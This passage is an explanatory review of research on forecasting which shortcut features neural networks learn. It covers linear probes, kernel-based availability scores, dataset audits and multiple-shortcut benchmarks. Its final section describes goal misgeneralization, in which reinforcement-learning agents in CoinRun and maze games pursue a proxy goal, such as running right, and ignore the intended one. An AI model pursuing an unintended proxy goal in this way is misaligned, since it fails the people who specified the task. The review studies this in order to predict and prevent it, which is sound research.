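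Evidence against an unwanted rule is easier to define in a prompt than in fine-tuning, but it works less reliably. Si and colleagues changed half of the examples in the prompt to contradict the unwanted rule, and measured how often the instruction-tuned model then followed the intended rule. In one comparison, the intended rule was to classify sentence pairs by genre (government documents or fiction), and the unwanted rule was to classify them by entailment. The model initially followed the genre rule 28.7% of the time. Contradictory examples raised this rate by 37.3 percentage points, but replacing the labels 0 and 1 with the names of the genres raised it by 66.8 points. When the intended rule was word overlap, contradictory examples raised the rate by 12.7 points and meaningful label names lowered it by 3.2 points.

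A forecast for in-context learning would therefore need to consider the prompt's wording as well as the features in the examples. The particular percentages are also dated, because the two GPT-3 models are several generations old. Comparing them suggests that instruction tuning can change a model's preferences considerably.

### Facts that support new learning

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested a related prediction on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each answer a random animal. If Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra", the model learned that Paris goes with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They never mentioned continents, and they then asked the model about places that fine-tuning had not covered, such as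 Munich.

A model can fit the training examples either by using the continent or by memorising an animal for each place. All the models reached perfect accuracy on these examples, so only their predictions for new places showed whether they had used the continent. Like the earlier experiments, this one tests whether fine-tuning will use a feature that the model already encodes, but here no second feature competes with it.

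Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the original answers from the model's activations at the last token of the place name. They measured the probe's accuracy on places it had not seen and subtracted the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They also measured recall, how often the pretrained model gave the correct original answer when asked. Across 70 relations, they correlated both measures with accuracy on new subjects after fine-tuning.

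| Predictor of accuracy on new subjects | Correlation across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear probe accuracy, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear probe accuracy, controlling for recall, number of answers, number of training subjects and word frequency | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear probe accuracy | 0.40 to 0.58 |

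A model can state a fact but still fail to use it when learning something new. The linear probe was a better predictor of whether it would use the fact. The controls matter because relations with more possible answers are harder for both the probe and the fine-tuned model, which would by itself produce a correlation. Random choices made little difference, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on one model with labels from 13 other categories, such as artefacts.

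The probe also predicts individual mistakes better than recall does, though most errors remain unexplained. If a fine-tuned model gave Munich the animal assigned to Asia, for example, Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for Munich. When several explanations matched an error, they divided the credit among them. The probe's top answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers at random. The pretrained model's own top answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

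A high correlation is less surprising given that the probe trains on the same places used for fine-tuning, and that both the probe and the fine-tuned model have to sort new places into the same groups. Training the probe is in effect a way to try the fine-tuning task with little compute. This makes the probe useful for forecasting, but the correlation does not show that making a relation more linear would make the model generalise better.

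### Making a feature harder to extract

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) changed extractability directly in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, a study of why language models sometimes recall a fact correctly in one language but get it wrong in another. They trained transformers with about 2 million parameters from scratch on invented facts, such as where and when people were born. Each fact appeared in sentence templates from one or both of two artificial languages, with names, cities and years spelled the same in both. The researchers could then test a model in one language on a fact it had seen only in the other.

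The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the training language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Blum and colleagues traced the difference to the use of language identity as a shortcut. If one city happens to appear more often in one language, knowing the language helps the model guess the city before it has learned the individual facts. A model that learns to separate the languages early tends to store facts separately for each.

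Two sets of new facts, equal in size, changed how well language identity predicted the answer. One made each city and year equally common in both languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences between the languages. Accuracy across languages was lowest when language predicted the answer best.

To vary extractability, they changed how the model received the text:

- With one token per word, almost every word in a template identified its language.
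- With one token per character and all templates in lower case, the model had to combine many characters to recognise the language.
- With one token per character and the second language's templates in capitals, single letters again indicated the language, except in names, which kept their normal spelling.

The model with lower-case characters consistently had the highest accuracy across languages for the same amount of shared data. The comparison between lower case and capitals is the most informative, because the tokenizer and the facts were the same. Using more templates, which made it harder to work out which ones belonged together, also improved accuracy, but using ten times as many facts or training for ten times as long did not.

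This is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence about cause than a correlation does, but it leaves an alternative explanation. Writing one language in capitals means the two languages share fewer characters, so the model has fewer opportunities to reuse what it learns about one language in the other. This could lower accuracy even if the model never used language identity as a shortcut. Blum and colleagues also set extractability by design and did not use a probe to check how much each change altered it.

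Blum and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four open models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Models were more consistent across two languages when the languages shared more tokens, with an average correlation of 0.69. Language relatedness is a confounder here, because related languages share both words and subject matter. Blum and colleagues interpret several earlier interventions in the same way, including one that gave translated words similar embeddings before pretraining and one that enlarged the shared vocabulary. Both improved transfer between languages and plausibly made language identity harder to extract.

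### From correlation to cause

There is a strong case that evidence against the shortcut affects which rule a model adopts. Experimenters varied the exception rate while keeping the model and features fixed, and higher rates usually moved models away from the shortcut. The causal case for extractability is weaker because most of the fine-tuning studies only observed it. Lovering and colleagues say that they have not established a causal relationship, and Mehri and Schütze also measured a property of the pretrained models without changing it.

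Such correlations can arise because the measurement overlaps with the outcome. To obtain the core feature's codelength on English sentences, Lovering and colleagues trained the model to separate exceptions from sentences with both features. The fine-tuned model has to make the same distinction to avoid the shortcut, so the correlation is partly built in. Such correlations can also have a common cause. Single words are common in pretraining text and may produce strong, consistent activations, which could make them both easy to extract and likely to influence a new classifier. The 20 pairings are also not independent, because they reuse three grammatical rules and a few types of shortcut.

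When Cruz and colleagues made the dash the core feature in one task and the shortcut in another, the model followed the dash in both, so its behaviour depended on the feature rather than its role. This helps only a little in isolating the effect of codelength, because a dash differs from an even number of spaces in many other ways.

A direct test would change how extractable a feature is in a pretrained model and then fine-tune on unchanged data. Lovering and colleagues suggest doing this by first training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, which may make grammatical features easier to extract. Cruz and colleagues propose curating the pretraining data or erasing an unwanted concept from the model's representations. The experiment could run as follows:

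1. Make several copies of one pretrained model. Train some on a task that requires the core feature, some on a task that requires the shortcut, and some on the same sentences with labels unrelated to either.
2. Measure both codelengths in every copy, using sentences that the intermediate tasks did not include.
3. Fine-tune all the copies on the same data at each exception rate, and record the rate at which each one begins to follow the core feature.
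4. Check whether that rate changes by the amount that the measured codelengths predict, using the relationship found in models without the intermediate training.

The copies trained on unrelated labels would show how much additional training alone changes the result. The main difficulty is that an intermediate task teaches a model to use a feature in its answers as well as to detect it. The experimenter could reduce this problem by reversing the intermediate task's labels in half the copies and replacing the output layer after that task. If the exception rate still changed only in copies whose codelengths had changed, extractability would be a much more convincing cause.

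## Forecasting shortcuts before training

A developer can measure features before any training run, as researchers did in the fine-tuning studies, to learn which shortcuts to test for. Experiments support the individual steps, but nobody appears to have validated the whole procedure.

### From a data set to a ranking

1. List the candidate features. The list should include the core feature, visible alternatives such as the background, and traces of how people collected the data, such as the camera or the hospital. A feature missing from the list gets no forecast.
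2. Estimate each feature's predictivity on the training set and count the exceptions, since only the exceptions reward a network for preferring the core feature. If nobody has labelled the feature, 500 random examples labelled by hand will place a predictivity of 0.95 within about two percentage points.
3. Measure availability on the planned model with its actual starting weights, whether random or pretrained. As with the probes described earlier, the sample should show the features in unrelated combinations.
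4. Rank the shortcuts by risk and write the ranking down, with a probability for each.
5. Build congruent and incongruent tests for the likeliest shortcuts. Tests built after training tend to target failures the developer has already noticed.
6. Train with several random seeds, run the tests, and compare the results with the optimal classifier and with networks trained on each feature alone.

The third step specifies the planned model because small design choices can change the result. *Neural Redshift* (2024) trained networks on images of handwritten digits beside a band of coloured pixels, where both the digit and the colour indicated the label. The networks learned colour more easily when the input to every activation function was multiplied by a small constant, and the digit more easily when the constant was intermediate. The complexity of the untrained networks' outputs also changed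 with the constant, so measuring it before training could have revealed the difference.

Some features appear in only part of the data, which complicates the second step. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) added a three-pixel line, red for one class and blue for the other, to 30% of the training images. A classifier that used the line and guessed on the remaining images would be right 65% of the time, which makes the feature look weak even though the line always matches the class when it appears. A developer should record both the accuracy on all images and the accuracy on images that contain the feature. In the paper's incongruent test, every image had the line of the opposite class.

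No tested formula combines predictivity and availability into one ranking. A developer can first rule out features that predict nothing, because the ResNet-50 trained on painted photographs learned to disregard texture. For the remaining features, the compression account gives a rough threshold. A background that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so on the 4,795 training photographs of Waterbirds, the bird rule saves about 1,370 bits in encoding the labels compared with the background rule. The forecast is that the network will use the background if the bird's codelength exceeds the background's by much more than that, and the bird if the difference is much smaller.

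### Kernel alignment on four data sets

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proposes formulas for availability and predictivity that work on real photographs. Let *y* be the list of true labels for *n* examples and *g* the list of labels that the feature would assign, where every label is +1 or −1.

predictability = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ *g*ᵢ

availability = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

*K* is the matrix of neural tangent kernel values for every pair of examples, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Availability is high when the network treats examples with the same feature value as similar. According to the kernel theory described earlier, the network learns such a feature quickly.

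The first formula gives the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, so a feature that is right 95% of the time scores 0.90. The paper reports 0.950 in that case, and its other values also appear to be plain match rates. The table gives both versions. The last column shows the shortcut's availability minus the true label's, under cross-entropy.

| Data set | Shortcut label | Reported value | Value by the formula | Availability gap |
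|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Colour of the digit | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.098 |
| Waterbirds | "Waterbird" only for a waterbird on water | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| CelebA | "Blond" only for a blond woman | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.020 |
| Dogs and Cats | "Cat" only for a dark cat | 0.975 | 0.950 | Above zero without pretraining for most of training; below zero with it |

These availability figures are not forecasts, because the tabulated gaps were measured at the 1,000th training update, about 27 passes through the data for Waterbirds. For the three photograph data sets, the researchers also chose the shortcut labels from trained networks' answers on test images. Networks trained on Waterbirds called 47% of waterbirds on land "waterbird", just under half, so the shortcut label for that group became "landbird". A label based on the background alone would have been different, with a match rate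 of 0.95.

A developer can compute the same score before training. If the last layer's weights start at zero, as they did in this paper, changing an earlier weight has no effect on the output. The kernel between two images is then just the product of their final activations, so computing the score takes only one pass through the network per image. The score describes the network at initialization, and training can change the earlier layers.

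The choice of images affects these scores more than the choice of formula. If the activations encode a shortcut twice as strongly as the core feature, and nothing else, the shortcut scores 0.97 and the core feature 0.24 on images where the two are unrelated. On training images where they agree 95% of the time, the scores are 0.99 and 0.87, because the core label usually matches the shortcut and so also aligns with the activations that encode it. The small gaps in the table come from training images like these, so they probably understate how much more available the shortcuts are.

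Even a clear gap does not settle which feature the network will use. Colored-MNIST has the largest gap, and early in training the network's predictions followed colour. By the end they followed the digit more closely, with about 92% accuracy on balanced test images, against more than 98% for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. This fits the compression account, because when colour is wrong for 5% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, the digit rule saves about 17,000 bits over the colour rule.

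An even simpler measure, which needs no network, is the share of raw-pixel variance that a feature accounts for. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that colour accounted for 25.43% of this variance in a version of Colored-MNIST where colour matched the label 90% of the time. Correlation between features distorts this measure too. Grouping the same images by digit would account for about 16% of the variance through colour alone, without counting the digit's shape.

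### An audit of medical data

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, carried out most of the first four steps before training a diagnostic model. Their method, G-AUDIT, scores each recorded attribute for utility (how strongly it is associated with the label) and detectability (how well a model can infer it from the input). They applied it to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. The last column shows how well a probing method called SPLIT recovered each attribute from models later trained to predict the diagnosis.

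| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Recovery from trained models (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

The three riskiest attributes are properties of the photograph rather than the patient. Image size can indicate which camera or clinic produced a picture, and a model could still infer the original size after Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped all the images. Skin colour shows why both scores are necessary, because a model can detect it fairly well but it carries no information about the diagnosis in this data set.

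To estimate the performance loss that a given utility could lead to, they added an artificial, fully detectable attribute with the same utility and measured how far performance could fall when it stopped predicting the label. In the worst case, performance fell by about 0.2 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

The evidence that detectability predicts anything about the trained model is mixed. On intensive-care records, detectability correlated with SPLIT recovery at 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of model. Across the seven attributes in the table, the rank correlation is only 0.46, although F-scores are hard to compare between an attribute with two values and one with many. SPLIT also measures what a model encodes, and a network can encode a feature without relying on it. The audit does not score the lesion itself, so it can rank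 the shortcuts against each other but cannot predict whether a model will rely more on any of them than on the core feature.

### Shortcuts missing from the list

ImageNet is one of the most studied data sets in machine learning, yet researchers missed one of its shortcuts for years. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. All the models they tested, including several trained on billions of images, lost some accuracy.

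Nobody would have listed the watermark by thinking about cartons, but highlighting the pixels that influenced a trained network revealed it. Another clue was that the ResNet-50 was right on only 48% of the validation cartons, which had no watermark. Training a small pilot network, then checking which pixels influence it and which classes have unusually low accuracy, could add such features to the list before the main run.

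A developer can also test for shortcuts without naming them, by changing the input in a way that should not change the right answer. Tanaka and colleagues did this by stretching the values of a mathematical problem without reordering them. Rank-based features withstood stretching best for two of the three types of algorithm but had the lowest scores of all on unstretched problems, so the ordinary test scores would have been misleading. This kind of test works only for changes the developer knows to be irrelevant, and it runs after training.

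### Several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two shortcuts together. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background conflicted with the label, by 11.2 points when only the object did, and by 69.2 points when both did.

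A forecaster who considers one shortcut at a time will underestimate this last drop. A single shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, but two independent ones leave only 0.12 bits. By the compression account, a network would need about 2.4 times as much data with two shortcuts as with one before a rule based on the car's shape compressed the data better.

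Removing one shortcut can strengthen the other. The table shows the accuracy loss, in percentage points, for ordinary training and the group DRO method described earlier.

| Training | Only the background conflicts | Only the object conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Group DRO, only the background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO, only the object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 |

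A ranking of shortcuts made for ordinary training no longer holds once a developer has corrected for the top one. The developer should then repeat the forecast for the corrected training set and keep all the incongruent tests, including those for shortcuts that looked harmless.

The ranking also depends on when the developer checks it. After one pass through the data, the network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

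### Pretraining and more data

On Dogs and Cats, the network trained from scratch depended on the animal's colour, and the shortcut label was more available than the true label both early and late in training. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the true label was more available throughout, and the network relied on it more. A forecast from random weights would have identified the wrong feature for the pretrained network.

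A model can also learn a shortcut in pretraining that is absent from the developer's own data. The CLIP models that Li and colleagues tested had never been trained on ImageNet's labels, but a watermark still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 percentage points. The web images used to pretrain CLIP include cartons with watermarks. A developer who measures predictivity only on the fine-tuning data would miss such a shortcut.

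The features a network relies on can change as the training set grows, so a developer should forecast shortcuts for the planned number of examples and repeat the forecast if that number changes much.

Availability can also miss a shortcut that the network learns late. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports an experiment that made the birds in Waterbirds smaller and trained a network from scratch. The background scored lower on availability than the true label, but the network ended up following the background. Early in training, the network had called every bird a landbird because most of them were, so any label that assigns "landbird" to most images scored well. Class frequency should be on the list of features, and a sample with equal numbers of each class would reduce this distortion.

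### Forecasts compared with outcomes

A fair test of the procedure would fix a ranking of named features before training and score it afterwards against incongruent tests. Nobody seems to have published such a test for availability. Lovering and colleagues, and Mehri and Schütze, took their measurements before fine-tuning but calculated their correlations after the outcomes were known. Marty and colleagues came closest by comparing the switching points their formula predicted with the observed ones.

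*From Data to Behavior* (2026) makes a related forecast for language models, estimating before fine-tuning how often a model will show an unintended behaviour afterwards. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a data set labelled "Panda", the estimate was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%, so the method got the direction right but badly underestimated the size. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings gave an estimate of 0%. On a smaller Qwen model, the paper's method took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning.

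Forecasting by judgement alone does worse than running a small experiment. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how training a model towards one tendency would change its other tendencies. The forecasts correlated with the outcomes at about 0.21 to 0.35. Fine-tuning other models and prompting a model to show the tendency both predicted the outcomes better, although these two comparisons covered only some of the cases. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts of its own changes were only weakly related to what happened. Neither study measured the availability of competing features, so their evidence about the procedure is indirect.

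### From classifiers to the goals of agents

If two goals earn an agent the same reward during reinforcement learning, the agent may learn the unintended one and pursue it competently outside training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It resembles shortcut learning, with a proxy goal in place of the shortcut feature.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. New agents trained with the coin placed randomly in only 2% of levels did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the basic finding and reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of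 the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

In both experiments, the researchers varied how often running right earned the reward (its predictivity), but they did not vary or measure its availability. Langosco and colleagues conjecture that running right was easier to learn than finding the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains the failure without availability. If situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal earns nearly the maximum average reward. The paper proposes instead training agents to minimise the largest gap between the reward they earn and the reward they could have earned.

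A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is more suggestive. They first always put the cheese in the top right corner, then let its position vary over a growing region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect guide. We would expect this from an availability effect, but it could also reflect how rarely location failed, since there was no separate measure of how easily the agents could see the cheese.

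In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that gems had accidentally been more available than lines, because shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most of these agents still preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

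The agents apparently learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels. Yellow contains both red and green, so either channel works in training. Replacing the textured backgrounds with black made the results for red and green lines more alike, so the backgrounds had probably made one channel easier to use. Changing the background comes close to varying availability, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not measure how easily an agent could read each channel. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line, and in a further set of 512 agents, some individual agents behaved unlike all the others. A forecast for an agent should therefore give the probability of each behaviour across seeds.

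Brown and Young (2026) attempted such forecasts in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, in one stage or two, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. They also fitted a score to every object for each agent. For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

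Brown and Young then predicted agents' preferences from the training sequence alone. Their method represents an agent by a few numbers and adjusts these in simulated training towards whatever would earn more reward. It then calculates which objects the simulated agent would choose. They report strong accuracy, including on types of training sequence that they did not use for fitting. However, the method's settings, which they interpret as the similarity of features, come from fitting the behaviour of trained agents. They did not measure feature availability in an untrained agent, so the forecasts depend on having trained similar agents before.

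Some AI safety researchers have proposed gathering published findings about networks' inductive biases into a shared collection, to check theories of how an advanced system would behave. The collection can rule out theories that contradict known results. But it adds no new measurements and does not vary feature availability, so its value for forecasting a particular agent's goal is unknown.

CoinRun would allow a direct test. An experimenter could train agents with coins of several sizes, keeping the share of levels with a random coin position fixed at, say, 0.5%, after checking that agents can learn to find coins of each size when the position is always random. If agents trained with larger coins pursued the coin more often, predictivity could not explain the difference, because running right would earn the reward equally often in every version.
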